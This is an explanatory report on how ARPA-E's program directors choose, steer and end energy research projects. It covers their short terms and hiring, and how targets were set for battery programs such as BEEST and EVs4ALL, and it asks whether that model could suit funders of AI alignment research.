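# Program manager discretion and active project management at ARPA-E, and their use for alignment research

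## ARPA-E and the powers of its program directors

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, funds high-risk research on energy technology. It pays universities, companies and national laboratories, usually for about three years at a time, to try ideas that private investors consider too uncertain, and runs no laboratories of its own. It expects many of these ideas to fail. ARPA-E gives an unusual amount of discretion to its program directors, a handful of technical experts who each join for a term of about three years. A program director picks a technical problem, recommends which teams to fund, and then supervises those teams closely. The director can rewrite a team's goals midway through a project or recommend that the agency stop funding it.

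### Where the agency came from

The idea for ARPA-E came from the National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise the US government on science. Their report on American competitiveness, *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* (released in 2005 and published in final form in 2007), recommended, among other things, an energy agency modeled on DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the 2005 committee wanted a very small staff that would turn over every three to four years, and a budget that would start at $300 million and rise to $1 billion a year.

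Congress created ARPA-E in the America COMPETES Act of 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, Congress appropriated no funds for the agency for fiscal year 2008, and the Bush administration requested none for 2009. ARPA-E received its first funding in 2009, with $15 million from an ordinary spending bill and $400 million from that year's economic stimulus act.

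The Defense Department founded DARPA in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to avoid further technological surprises. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) puts its budget at about $3 billion a year and its staff at roughly 100 program managers, DARPA's name for program directors. The paper identifies four elements of the "ARPA model". The agency is free of many of the usual rules on hiring and contracting. Its program managers design their own programs. They use their own judgment in choosing projects. They also practice active project management, meaning that they review a project often while it runs and can change its tasks, milestones, budget or length, or end it early.

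All four of those researchers worked on the National Academies' 2017 assessment, two as committee members and two as consultants, so the two accounts are not independent. DARPA's practice also varied more than the model suggests. The same researchers write that in the 1960s and again in the 1990s, DARPA issued broad calls and relied on choosing the right people. Two directors, George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether from 2001 to 2008, put more emphasis on milestones that a project had to meet to continue. Congress was therefore copying DARPA during one of its stricter periods. The legislators who negotiated the final text of the 2007 act wrote that ARPA-E should start projects quickly and "just as quickly terminate or restructure projects" that missed their milestones.

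ARPA-E's first staff questioned the DARPA model before adopting it, with a former DARPA deputy director as consultant. ARPA-E collects outside reviews and lets applicants respond to them, whereas DARPA's program managers can choose teams without consulting outside reviewers, and DARPA does not show applicants its reviews. Azoulay and colleagues attribute this difference to clean energy being an easier political target than defense. ARPA-E also has no military customer for what its teams invent, so it employs advisers who help the teams find a market.

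Earlier imitations of DARPA had gone badly. From 1977 to 2000, the Department of Energy ran a small office for novel, high-risk research. It operated under civil service rules and within the department's ordinary hierarchy, and the National Academies judged that it never achieved "transformational" results. The Department of Homeland Security got its own version in 2002, but an analyst told Congress in 2007 that budget and policy officials there had taken over the investment decisions. Both offices were also tiny (the homeland security one had $38 million in fiscal 2007, against DARPA's $3.1 billion), so it is unclear from these two cases whether a lack of independence or a lack of money held them back.

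### Who recommends and who decides

ARPA-E has one director, who heads the agency, and had 16 program directors in 2016. The President appoints the director with the consent of the Senate, and the director reports directly to the Secretary of Energy. Section 16538 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* divides the work between the two jobs roughly as follows.

| Decision | Program director | Agency's director |
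|---|---|---|
| Starting a program | Sets its research goals, after workshops and talks with outside experts | Approves every new program |
| Choosing projects | Selects them "on the basis of merit" | Develops the funding criteria and makes the awards |
| Technical milestones | Monitors the progress of projects | Establishes milestones to assess the success of programs |
| Restructuring or ending | Recommends restructuring a program, or ending a partnership or a whole project | Ends programs that are not achieving their goals |

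In practice, program directors have less power over which projects are funded than the word "selects" suggests. The program director usually chairs a Merit Review Board, which reviews the applications and makes recommendations. The "selection official", whom the National Academies identify as the agency's director, makes the final choice. The law also lists milestones among the duties of the agency's director, but program directors negotiate them with each team.

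So a program director can neither fund a project nor end one alone. Descriptions of the agency often omit this. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), which announces the National Academies' second review of the agency, describes program directors as using their own discretion to choose which projects get funded. This is a fair enough description of where the judgment happens, since the program director frames the problem, reads the reviews and draws up the first list of promising applicants before the agency's director sees the field. The approval step still matters because a second person has to sign off on every unusual choice.

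### How this differs from ordinary peer review

Most public research funders handle uncertainty by asking a panel of experts to score each proposal. The funder averages the reviewers' scores, ranks the proposals and funds them from the top down until the money runs out. The reasoning is that specialists know the most about what is likely to work, and that several opinions are safer than one.

Averaging reviewers' scores can favor proposals that nobody dislikes over ones that some reviewers love. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of five, and another 5, 5 and 1. The first wins, with an average of 4 against about 3.7, even though two of the three reviewers gave the second the highest possible score. Azoulay and colleagues call the resulting set of proposals "minimally controversial", and they cite research finding that reviewers are biased against novelty. This may matter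 little to a funder that wants steady progress, but one that hopes a few extreme successes will make up for many failures could end up rejecting the proposals it exists to fund. ARPA-E asks reviewers for scores, as other funders do, but it doesn't have to rank proposals by them and often departs from them.

The other difference is who controls the project after the award. Under a conventional grant the researchers do, and there is decent evidence for this approach. Azoulay and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who may change direction as they please, published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose National Institutes of Health grants had aims fixed in advance. This seems to count against ARPA-E's approach, which takes control away from researchers. Its defenders answer that the program director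 does the exploring instead, by designing the program and picking its projects. They may be right, but the approach then depends heavily on hiring the right program directors.

The legal basis for this supervision is the cooperative agreement, the form most ARPA-E awards take. By law, federal agencies use this type of award when they expect to have "substantial involvement" in the funded work. ARPA-E's standard terms allow it to intervene at any time, take part in the "direction and redirection" of the technical work, and redirect or end a project that misses its milestones. Awardees, which the agency calls "performers", therefore agree in advance that it may change their technical goals, a change to which the holder of an ordinary grant might reasonably object.

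### The life of a project

Projects enter ARPA-E by two routes. A focused program uses a single call to fund a set of projects, all aimed at a stated technical target. An OPEN solicitation, which ARPA-E issues every three years, invites ideas from any area of energy technology. Both routes follow much the same steps.

A recent focused program illustrates how ARPA-E selects and manages projects. ARPA-E's *Stimulate Utilization of Plentiful Energy in Rocks Through High-Temperature Original Technologies (SUPERHOT)* (2026), published in January 2025 and modified three times since, calls for ways to produce geothermal power from reservoirs hotter than 375 °C. Applicants had about five weeks to send a concept paper of at most four pages, which spares weak candidates the work of a full proposal. Reviewers judge it equally on the technology's likely impact and on its scientific and technical merit.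 ARPA-E then encourages some applicants to submit a full proposal and discourages the rest. Full proposals, with up to 20 pages of technical argument plus budgets and forms, were due in March 2026. At this stage impact, technical merit and the quality of the team count for 30 percent each, and the management plan for 10. Applicants were given five days to answer the reviewers' comments in at most three pages, and selection was to follow in April. Between selection and award, the program director and the team negotiate milestones, which are results due by set dates, some of them every quarter. Work was to run from July 2026 to July 2029, with quarterly reports, site visits and calls. If a team misses a milestone, ARPA-E may renegotiate the plan, or suspend or terminate the award. A few are go/no-go milestones, and missing one of these puts the whole project in question. ARPA-E funding eventually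 ends for successful teams too, since the agency expects other funders to take over.

On those dates, a SUPERHOT project takes four and a half years from call to finish, which is longer than a program director's term. The agency moved faster with its first call, which it issued in May 2009, and made its first awards that October. It received 3,700 concept papers, encouraged 334 full applications, and chose 37 projects, or about 1% of the ideas submitted.

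ARPA-E sets aside a project's full cost at the start, so that a later budget cut does not end funding for a team that is meeting its milestones. It then pays the money out gradually, as the team submits invoices. Awardees normally cover at least 20 percent of the cost, though universities, nonprofits and small businesses can pay less.

### Scale

ARPA-E is small by the standards of government research. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that, by the National Academies' latest count, the agency has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects since 2009. That is roughly $2.5 million a project, close to the average award of $2.7 million that the Academies reported in 2017. A test of whether a concept works might run for 6 to 18 months on less than $1 million, while developing a laboratory prototype typically takes three years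 and $2 million to $10 million. The agency's annual budget has moved between about $200 million and $450 million, and President Trump has repeatedly tried to shrink or abolish the agency. The Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2027, *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, puts its staff at the equivalent of up to 63 full-time employees.

The National Academies count at least 173 companies that grew out of ARPA-E projects and $15.2 billion that those companies have raised from private investors. Lowry adds that companies that won awards later gained more patents and more follow-on funding than companies that applied and lost. That gap could reflect good selection as much as useful money or good management, because program directors try to pick the better companies. The Academies' 2017 committee named empowered program directors and active project management among the agency's defining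 features, but added that their presence "does not ensure success".

### Why funders of alignment research might look at it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. It includes developing training methods that give a system the intended goals and tests that would reveal when it has other goals.

Azoulay and colleagues describe the kinds of research that suit an agency like ARPA-E, and alignment seems to meet several of their conditions. They look for a clear mission, an existing technology that is little explored and has a lot of room to improve, and a field in which private firms do too little because they cannot capture all of the benefit. An AI company that pays for safety research is plausibly in that position, since its competitors and the public also gain from the results. Alignment researchers also disagree about which approaches are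 worth pursuing, and averaging reviewers' scores would tend to favor proposals that no reviewer objected to.

The mission also has to break down into goals that a funder can quantify and track, which is a much harder condition to meet. Teams designing wells for SUPERHOT can aim at electricity for $30 per megawatt-hour, but there is no agreed unit for how closely an AI system's goals match its users' intentions. Azoulay and colleagues give the BRAIN Initiative, a federal effort to understand the human brain, as an example of a mission that may be a poor fit, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. Alignment research could have the same problem.

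A funder may not be able to adopt the other parts of the model without the milestones. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the four elements depend on one another, so free choice of projects may work less well without active management afterwards. They present this as a proposal and note that it remains unexplored for research programs. DARPA's history gives some reason to doubt that the elements work only together. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, came out of the 1960s, when the agency mostly chose what to fund based on the people involved.

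## Hiring program directors and replacing them

ARPA-E has about 16 program directors, who each stay three to five years, so it has to hire roughly three to five new ones a year. That rate could be hard to sustain in a field as small as alignment research.

### Whom ARPA-E hires

ARPA-E looks for senior researchers who have also led other people's work. In its job posting, *Program Director*, it asks for a doctorate in science or engineering, at least 10 years of research and development experience, a record of leadership and some business sense. Applicants also write a two-page concept for a new program. It is built around questions credited to George Heilmeier, DARPA director in the 1970s, about what the applicant is trying to do (explained "using absolutely no jargon"), how people do it today, what could go wrong, and what mid-term and final "exams" would check for success. ARPA-E does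 not hold new directors to the concept they applied with. It uses the concept to see how they find and approach problems, which seems sensible because a director's first task is to choose a problem.

The agency finds most candidates by word of mouth. According to the National Academies' 2017 assessment, current and former program directors suggest names and tell people in their field whether the job is worth taking. The agency also recruits at its own events. Members of the Academies' committee saw the deputy director for technology ask the audience for résumés at one workshop, three project kickoff meetings and the 2016 annual summit. A fellowship brings in people at the start of their careers, and the agency expects some of them to return as program directors 10 to 15 years later.

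ARPA-E can hire this informally because Congress exempted it from the civil service rules. The agency's governing law, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—energy*, lets its director appoint up to 120 people, use private recruiting firms, and set the pay of scientists and engineers. Since 2011 the law has capped that pay at a level on the scale for senior federal officials, plus extra payments of at most $25,000 a year. The Energy Department's other research offices have no such exemption, and the National Academies thought those offices might have trouble attracting highly qualified people as a result.

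The committee collected data on 32 program directors, all of whom held research doctorates. Since their final degree, nine had worked only in academia, 11 only in industry, and 12 in both. The committee judged career stage by year of first degree. Directors who graduated before 1985 managed 43 percent of the projects, those who graduated between 1985 and 2000 managed 41 percent, and those who graduated after 2000 managed 16 percent.

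Of the 32, 29 were men and 3 were women. The committee had no data on the pool of qualified people, so it could not tell whether the imbalance reflected that pool or a fault in the agency's recruiting. Word of mouth could be part of the cause, since people tend to recommend colleagues from their own circles, and the exemption removes rules that would require a more open competition.

Program directors told the committee that they joined ARPA-E to work on more original technology than industry or most government programs would support. The budget also attracted them, because it let them back roughly 20 projects at a time. Even at the largest technology or venture capital firm, they would have expected to back two or three.

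### Why terms are short

The law limits a program director's term to three years but doesn't limit how many times the agency may renew it. The 2017 committee recommended a single extension, for instance to let a director finish setting up a new program. ARPA-E now says terms typically last three to five years. Employees of national laboratories, universities and nonprofits can also join on loan for up to four years under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

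The main argument for short terms is that someone with no career in the agency has no reason to avoid risks. A permanent official who backs a failure may miss a promotion, and one who ends a popular project makes enemies who will be around for years. Program directors told the National Academies that the deadline motivated them to find and support promising ideas, whereas people in permanent jobs build up constituencies. The committee also heard that managers at the department's electricity office had typically stayed for a very long time, and that the constituents they had acquired inhibited debate.

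This is mostly testimony from people who chose the job, and the committee itself called it anecdotal. The argument also leaves out directors' careers after ARPA-E. The agency advertises in its job posting that the position can help "catapult" people into their next one. Of the 16 directors who had left by May 2017, five were in industry, five in academia, and two elsewhere in the federal government, while four had held a mixture of such jobs. A director who will soon be looking for work might prefer a project that shows results within three years to a bolder one that needs 15.

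The most obvious objection to three-year terms is that the work takes longer than that. The National Academies found that program directors spend their first 12 to 18 months managing inherited projects, designing a program and soliciting proposals. A director on a single three-year term therefore has 18 to 24 months left to manage new projects, which typically run for two to three years. Many directors will leave before their own projects finish, and well before anyone knows whether the technology was worth developing. Staying five years would let directors see most of their projects finish, but they would still leave before the technology's value was known.

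The committee also cited a 2011 analysis by Manso, which concluded that motivating exploratory research takes both tolerance for failure and long time horizons. Short terms may help with tolerance, since failure hurts a departing director less, but they work against long horizons. They also let a director start a risky program and leave before having to answer for it, which could encourage carelessness as well as boldness.

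### What happens to projects when a director leaves

In the data that Goldstein and Kearney analyzed for the National Academies, 70 percent of ARPA-E projects changed program director at least once, and the average project had 0.89 changes. About a fifth changed director at a rate of at least once every two years.

Goldstein and Kearney found no sign that changing a project's director hurt the project, even though the new director had not chosen it and had to learn it from scratch. They used data on 234 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, and controlled for the type of organization, the size of the initial award and the project's planned length. Projects that had changed director were no more or less likely to end early, to finish with a green status rating (meeting their milestones) or to finish with a red one (having missed critical milestones). They were more likely to have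 filed a patent application.

This is decent evidence that handovers don't regularly wreck projects, because most projects in the sample went through one and the damage would probably have shown up. But a moderate harm could easily fail to reach statistical significance in a sample of this size, and the committee acknowledged that data from the agency's first six years could not support very firm conclusions.

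The result on patents is harder to interpret because ARPA-E did not assign changes of director at random. The longer a project runs, the more time it has to lose its director and to produce something patentable. Controlling for planned length only partly corrects for this, since the agency extends projects by half a year on average and presumably extends promising ones more readily. An extended project would then be more likely to have both a new director and a patent application, even if the new director contributed nothing. A new director with no stake in a predecessor's choices may improve a project, but the correlation could also be due to the extra time.

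Early endings could also bias the comparison. A project that the agency stops after nine months has had little chance to change directors, so projects that did change will tend to look safer than they were. The status ratings could mislead as well, because the program director assigns them and can also renegotiate the milestones behind them. A new director could turn a struggling team's rating green by relaxing its milestones, even if the research hadn't improved.

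All of these projects also belonged to an agency that plans for its program directors to leave. ARPA-E hires technical contractors partly to make handovers between program directors easier, and gives every project a technology-to-market adviser, who helps the team find investors and customers. All program directors have to be in the office twice a month, when they share lessons from their programs. Some senior staff also work across programs. In 2020, the associate director for technology, Isik Kizilyalli, was a program director himself, helped recruit others and coordinated project management across the agency.

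The contractors may matter most for continuity. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), its budget request to Congress, puts ARPA-E's spending on support contractors at $17.1 million a year, more than the $14.9 million it spends on its own employees' salaries and benefits. But the 2017 committee gathered no data on them. One difficulty was that contractors who gave a formal interview might have broken the rule against outsiders speaking for the government. It is therefore unclear how much the smooth handovers depend on contractors, and whether another funder could copy the short terms without paying for similar support.

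Staffing has also tightened since those projects ran. The Department of Energy counted the equivalent of 71 full-time staff at ARPA-E in fiscal 2024 and 67 in 2025, and asked for 58 in 2026. Across the department, the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026) reports that more than 2,700 federal staff have left under the current Trump administration and that the number of grants management specialists has fallen by 47 percent. If handovers were harmless because ARPA-E had experienced support staff, the 2017 result may no longer hold.

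### How hiring has changed

The National Academies' second review, published in August 2026, is more critical of the agency's hiring than the first. According to Lowry, it found that ARPA-E has shifted toward hiring late-career people and those with a background at national laboratories, and away from people who had worked only in industry. Many of today's program directors had held leadership positions before they arrived, but a large majority had never had a role at a startup. Lowry doesn't give percentages, so we can't compare these findings with the 2017 figures to measure the shift.

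ARPA-E's own rules may explain part of it. The youngest director in the 2017 data had received a first degree in 2007, and would have struggled to meet the current requirement of a doctorate and 10 years of research experience. The pay ceiling probably deters people in industry more than those in universities. Companies also cannot lend employees to the agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, whereas national laboratories can. For fiscal 2026, the Department of Energy planned to keep 13 staff on such loans at ARPA-E while cutting the agency's own employees from 54 to 45, which would increase the share of staff on loan.

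Older directors may not be more cautious. Someone near retirement has less of a career to protect, so the argument for short terms implies that they should be bolder. Hiring from the national laboratories seems a better reason for concern, because the Energy Department funds them. A director who expects to return to a laboratory has a future to protect elsewhere in the department, which weakens the main argument for short terms. The lack of startup experience could matter because many ARPA-E teams go on to form companies, though the agency's technology-to-market advisers may make up for some of it. Lowry cites no evidence that directors from startups choose better projects.

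The committee recommended that ARPA-E stop relying on whoever comes forward and develop "a proactive hiring strategy" aimed at a range of expertise and career stages. It also wanted performance measures that reward risk taking while keeping investments focused on gaps in energy technology. This suggests that the committee did not think short terms alone would make directors take risks. Such measures will be difficult to design, since most results arrive after a director has left. The agency would have to judge risk taking by the projects a director chose, and could end up rewarding projects that merely look unusual.

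The committee had ties to the agency. ARPA-E paid for the study, and the National Academies disclosed conflicts of interest for two members. One was a partner in a firm that invests in clean energy companies, some of which ARPA-E has funded. The other oversaw national laboratory staff who held ARPA-E awards. The Academies said they could find nobody equally qualified without a conflict. If anything, these ties would have inclined the committee to favor the agency, which makes the committee's criticism of the hiring more believable.

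### Conflicts of interest

Program directors are prone to the same kind of conflict, because ARPA-E hires them from the fields it funds. A director on loan from a national laboratory is still employed by that laboratory, which may apply to the director's program. A director near the end of a term may hope for a job at a company whose project they supervise.

ARPA-E classes program directors as holding "positions of public trust", checks their backgrounds before they start, and requires them to report their finances. A federal criminal law, section 208 of Title 18, bars executive branch staff, including those on loan, from taking a substantial part in any matter that would affect their own finances, those of an outside employer, or those of a prospective employer with whom they are negotiating. Unless the agency grants a waiver or an exemption applies, a director with such a conflict has to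 leave the application or project to someone else. Because ARPA-E has so few program directors, the replacement will often know the technology less well.

The law does not cover intellectual loyalties. A director who has spent 20 years on one type of battery may have no financial interest in it and still overrate proposals that use it. This risk is probably greater with the late-career specialists ARPA-E now tends to hire. The agency's main safeguard is that colleagues challenge a director's ideas before a program begins.

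## Designing a program around a technical target

A program director does months of groundwork before colleagues challenge the idea for a program. This work takes up so much of a director's term that most create only one program, according to Azoulay and colleagues. A program might then give ten teams $3 million each. The director sets a technical target beforehand, which limits what those teams can propose, and ARPA-E later judges their work against it.

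### From an idea to a funding call

The program director first looks for what ARPA-E calls "white space", a useful area of technology that other funders have left alone. This may be a technology that nobody will fund at a particular stage of its development, or one just beyond what anyone can currently build. According to the National Academies, ARPA-E's technical staff find these areas by reading the scientific literature, visiting universities and companies, commissioning outside studies and publishing requests for information. One of the first program directors spent six months canvassing people who worked on power grids.

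Program directors also ask colleagues elsewhere in the Energy Department whether anyone is already working on the idea. One director took blank stares, or the reply "that will never work", as a sign of being on the right track. Such reactions suggest nobody is working on the idea, but people would react the same way to an idea that really won't work.

The 2017 committee found that new programs came almost entirely from ideas that candidates had pitched in their job interviews. The agency can also steer the search for programs through hiring, for instance by choosing a geologist in the hope of getting a geothermal program. In December 2026, ARPA-E began testing another way to explore. Patel reports in *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (2026) that the agency wants to make funding decisions faster and find opportunities beyond its established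 programs.

Once a program director has found a promising area, ARPA-E invites scientists, engineers and businesspeople to a workshop to assess the current technology and discuss which performance targets would be "aggressive yet reachable". *EVs4ALL Annual Meeting* (Cheeseman, 2025) describes the October 2021 workshop for EVs4ALL, a program on car batteries. The workshop drew 120 people from 70 organizations. Half of the attendees came from companies, and the rest from universities, government agencies and national laboratories. Separate panels covered carmaking, charging and batteries, and the funding call followed about six months later. The mix is useful because a battery chemist may not know what a carmaker would pay for. But many of the people who can say what is reachable are also likely applicants, so they have a reason to recommend a target that suits their own technology.

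Not every workshop leads to a program. A director who wants to go ahead must first answer a set of questions. The best-known list of such questions is Heilmeier's, which ARPA-E also asks applicants for the job to answer. It covers the aim, current practice, what is new in the approach and why it might succeed, who cares and what difference success would make, the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the mid-term and final "exams".

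The question about exams probably contributes the most to setting a numerical target, because a director describing a final exam has to say what result would pass. The "Who cares?" question connects that number to something a buyer wants.

The director then pitches the program to the other program directors, whose job is to challenge it. ARPA-E calls this "constructive confrontation", a practice it adapted from Intel under chief executive Andy Grove. Staff can criticize an idea's technical merits without fear of reprisal. Several former program directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it. Most of these colleagues work on other energy technologies, so they are probably better at spotting a weak assumption than an error in, say, battery chemistry. The evidence that the practice improves programs comes mostly from people who took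 part in it.

After revising the plan, the program director asks the agency's director to approve it. ARPA-E then publishes a call that states the targets and invites proposals. In June 2026 it announced $72 million for two focused programs, ROCKS on critical minerals and MAGNITO on magnets (Edwards, *DOE's ARPA-E Unveils $72M for Critical Minerals, Magnet R&D Projects*, 2026). A call can also prescribe how applicants calculate their figures. *PROPEL 1K SBIR STTR*, the call for the PROPEL-1K program on energy storage for aircraft, trains and ships, includes a method for calculating the lifetime cost of storage, which makes it harder for applicants to choose a method that favors their own design.

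### Working back from the car to the battery

A program director usually derives a target from the cost or performance at which people would adopt a technology. One example is BEEST (Batteries for Electrical Energy Storage in Transportation), which ARPA-E opened in 2010. ARPA-E's short program summary, *BEEST*, gives the purpose as developing batteries that would let electric cars match or beat gasoline cars on price and performance.

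The call translated this purpose into three numerical targets. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) quotes them as more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram, more than 300 watt-hours per liter, and a cost of $250 or less per kilowatt-hour. All three applied to the complete battery pack, including its casing and electronics, not just the cells. At the time, a typical lithium-ion pack cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour.

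Danielson (2011), in *The BEEST*, sets out the reasoning behind these numbers. Danielson, the program director, put the cost of a gasoline car at about 24 cents a mile and assumed that drivers needed a range of at least 250 miles to stop worrying about running out of charge. At a quarter of a kilowatt-hour per mile, a 250-mile car needs a pack that holds 62.5 kilowatt-hours. Danielson then calculated what an electric car would cost per mile at different battery prices and ranges. Some of the results were:

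| Pack price per kWh | Car with 100-mile range | Car with 250-mile range |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | 27¢ a mile | 42¢ a mile |
| $250 | 21¢ | 27¢ |
| $200 | 20¢ | 25¢ |
| $150 | 19¢ | 23¢ |

BEEST's target of $250 per kilowatt-hour was a large step toward matching the cost of a gasoline car, but by Danielson's figures, the 250-mile car would still have cost 3 cents a mile more. The pack would have had to cost about $175 per kilowatt-hour to break even.

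The target for energy per kilogram seems to follow from a limit on the pack's weight. Danielson pairs the 62.5 kilowatt-hour pack with 208 watt-hours per kilogram, which works out to 300 kilograms. The figures for other ranges give the same weight, so a longer range requires each kilogram to store more energy.

The targets would have changed the battery pack of one 250-mile car as follows. The earlier weight and volume are calculated from Danielson's figures for existing packs, 100 watt-hours per kilogram and 200 watt-hours per liter.

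| 62.5 kWh pack | Existing technology | At BEEST's targets |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 625 kg | 313 kg |
| Volume | 313 liters | 208 liters |
| Cost | $50,000 to $75,000 | $15,625 |

Before BEEST, then, the battery alone would have cost more than most new cars.

### What the target left open

BEEST's targets specified how a pack had to perform without saying what it should be made from. Danielson lists ten prototype projects and four smaller "seedlings", with a combined budget of $52.8 million over three years. (Goldstein and Kearney give the program's allocation as $35 million, so it seems to have grown.) The teams tried very different routes to the same numbers:

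- Applied Materials, which makes equipment for semiconductor factories, received $4.4 million for a new way to manufacture lithium-ion batteries. It projected that its process and materials would cut the cost of a pack from $610 to $248 per kilowatt-hour.
- Envia Systems received $4.0 million to pair a new cathode (the positive electrode) with an anode (the negative one) made of silicon and carbon.
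- PolyPlus received $5.0 million for a lithium-air battery, which uses oxygen from the air, and aimed for 600 watt-hours per kilogram.
- FastCAP received $6.7 million for capacitors, which store electric charge on carbon surfaces instead of through a chemical reaction.

Other teams worked on magnesium-ion, zinc-air and flow batteries. A target for, say, the capacity of a silicon anode would have excluded most of these projects. Because the program specified only the result, ARPA-E could fund both designs that were close to market and designs that were further off but might eventually store much more energy.

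Even a target that names no technology can favor some over others. Lithium iron phosphate batteries cost less than nickel-based ones but store less energy per kilogram, so a strict minimum on that measure counts against them. Yet according to Cheeseman's figures, their share of the electric car market rose from 25 percent in 2021 to 45 percent in 2025. Carmakers evidently accepted some extra weight in return for a lower price. BEEST set separate thresholds, so a battery's lower cost could not offset its extra weight.

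### What became of BEEST's target

The cost of commercial batteries eventually fell far below BEEST's target. Cheeseman reports that ARPA-E set its 2022 EVs4ALL targets against a state of the art of $120 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the 62.5 kilowatt-hour pack costs $7,500, less than half of BEEST's target.

Progress on weight is harder to judge. pv magazine's *Millions in government funding to advance batteries* (2024) gives 285 watt-hours per kilogram and 650 watt-hours per liter for generally available batteries. These figures are probably for cells. If so, cells would have to make up at least 70 percent of a pack's weight for the pack to reach BEEST's target of 200 watt-hours per kilogram. The volume target looks easier, since cells would need to fill only a little less than half of the pack.

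The BEEST teams had much further to go when Danielson presented their results in September 2011. Envia's high-energy cells, which were small coin cells rather than car batteries, had lasted just over 100 charging cycles. BEEST's secondary targets called for 1,000 cycles, each using 80 percent of the battery's capacity. In a car with a 250-mile range, 100 such cycles would cover about 20,000 miles, and 1,000 would cover about 200,000. Danielson's data for PolyPlus covered only 27 discharges. These results came partway through the program, so they don't show how the projects ended. Envia had attracted a $17 million follow-on investment led by General Motors' venture arm.

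BEEST probably deserves little credit for the fall in battery prices. Cheeseman describes Chinese manufacturers increasing production, driving down costs and switching to lithium iron phosphate, none of which required the new chemistries that BEEST had funded. Some of BEEST's research may have helped, but an industry can reach a program's target without the program's help.

A target can also influence an industry by giving companies a number to aim at. ARPA-E's GRIDS program, which began in 2010, funded only storage technologies with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues write that this figure became the industry's de facto benchmark. Their evidence is weak, since their example is a single company that announced a price below $100. Such a round number might also have become the benchmark without the program.

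### Which fields suit this model

BEEST is a test case for the conditions that Azoulay and colleagues set for using the ARPA model: measurable goals, a little-explored technology, and a gap left by private firms. The program clearly had measurable goals. Congress wanted ARPA-E to reduce oil imports and emissions, electric cars would do both, and Danielson could specify in numbers the battery that a competitive electric car would need. But the most important number, cost, was partly an estimate. Researchers can weigh a battery and measure the energy it stores, but they can only project the cost of making it in a factory that doesn't exist yet. Applied Materials' $248 was such a projection.

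The condition about unexplored technology fits BEEST less well. The researchers explain this condition with an S-curve, a graph of a technology's performance against the research effort spent on it. Performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. They think the ARPA model works best near the start of the curve and poorly for extending an established technology. Lithium-air batteries were near the start in 2010, but companies had sold lithium-ion batteries since 1991, and BEEST funded both. Lithium-ion then delivered the lower prices. This is consistent with the S-curve, since extra effort improves performance fastest in the middle. It suggests that anyone designing a program for technology at the start of a curve has to consider how much the established technology will improve in the meantime.

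BEEST met the third condition better in 2010 than it would have later. New energy technologies usually need a lot of capital and must compete with established suppliers as soon as they go on sale. That could justify public money for batteries that no carmaker was ready to buy. Once manufacturers were competing to supply electric cars, there was less reason to think companies would neglect battery research, although they might still have avoided the riskiest chemistries.

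These conditions are a reasonable guide, but Azoulay and colleagues derived them from how DARPA and ARPA-E operate, without comparing programs that met the conditions with programs that did not.

### How targets go wrong

A program director can calculate a target correctly from a mistaken idea of what buyers need. BEEST assumed that drivers wanted at least 250 miles of range. Cheeseman, who directed the $45 million EVs4ALL program, challenged that kind of assumption with two imaginary cars driving 860 miles from Orlando to Washington. One has a 400-mile range and takes an hour to charge, while the other has a 200-mile range, charges in 15 minutes and costs $10,000 less. The short-range car stops more often but arrives 15 minutes earlier. If drivers can charge that quickly, paying for a larger battery makes less sense.

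EVs4ALL therefore put charging speed among its main targets, along with cold-weather performance and durability. As Cheeseman presented them in June 2025, its metrics for battery cells included:

| Metric | Small vehicles | Large vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Energy by weight | Over 200 Wh/kg | Over 400 Wh/kg |
| Energy by volume | Over 500 Wh/liter | Over 900 Wh/liter |
| Average charging power | Over 1.9 kW/kg | Over 1.3 kW/kg |
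| Charging time | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cycles before capacity falls to 90 percent | Over 1,500 | Over 750 |
| Cost | Under $60/kWh | Under $60/kWh |

The program had two categories partly because a team can often improve one of these qualities by sacrificing another, for example with a cell that stores a lot of energy but wears out after 100 cycles. ARPA-E usually guards against this by setting several targets at once. BEEST had secondary targets for power, safety and a ten-year life, among others. MOSAIC, a 2014 solar program, set targets for one type of panel to convert over 30 percent of sunlight, be less than 2.5 centimeters thick and cost less than $125 per square meter. EVs4ALL also planned to require applicants to submit models of how its metrics affected each other.

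Adding metrics makes success harder to achieve and to define. In 2025, Cheeseman said that at least one EVs4ALL team had achieved five-minute charging and a couple had substantially beaten the cold-weather target, but named none that had met every target. When a team meets only some targets, ARPA-E has to decide which misses to excuse because of good results on the others.

The market can also overtake a target while teams are still working toward it. Cheeseman told the EVs4ALL teams that their cost targets had seemed reasonable in 2022. The Chinese battery maker CATL announced major price cuts in early 2024, and in April 2025 it launched a sodium battery that keeps 90 percent of its energy at −40 °C. The program's cold-weather metric went down only to −20 °C. Cheeseman concluded that the program and its projects had to respond.

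Part of the problem is that a target's difficulty depends on when the product will go on sale. BEEST's $250 target was demanding for a three-year project, but too easy for a design that would need another decade to reach the market. By 2022, a team that had only just met it would have been trying to sell batteries at twice the market price. Program directors therefore need to estimate what competitors will offer when a new product goes on sale, and Cheeseman's experience suggests that this is hard to forecast even three years ahead.

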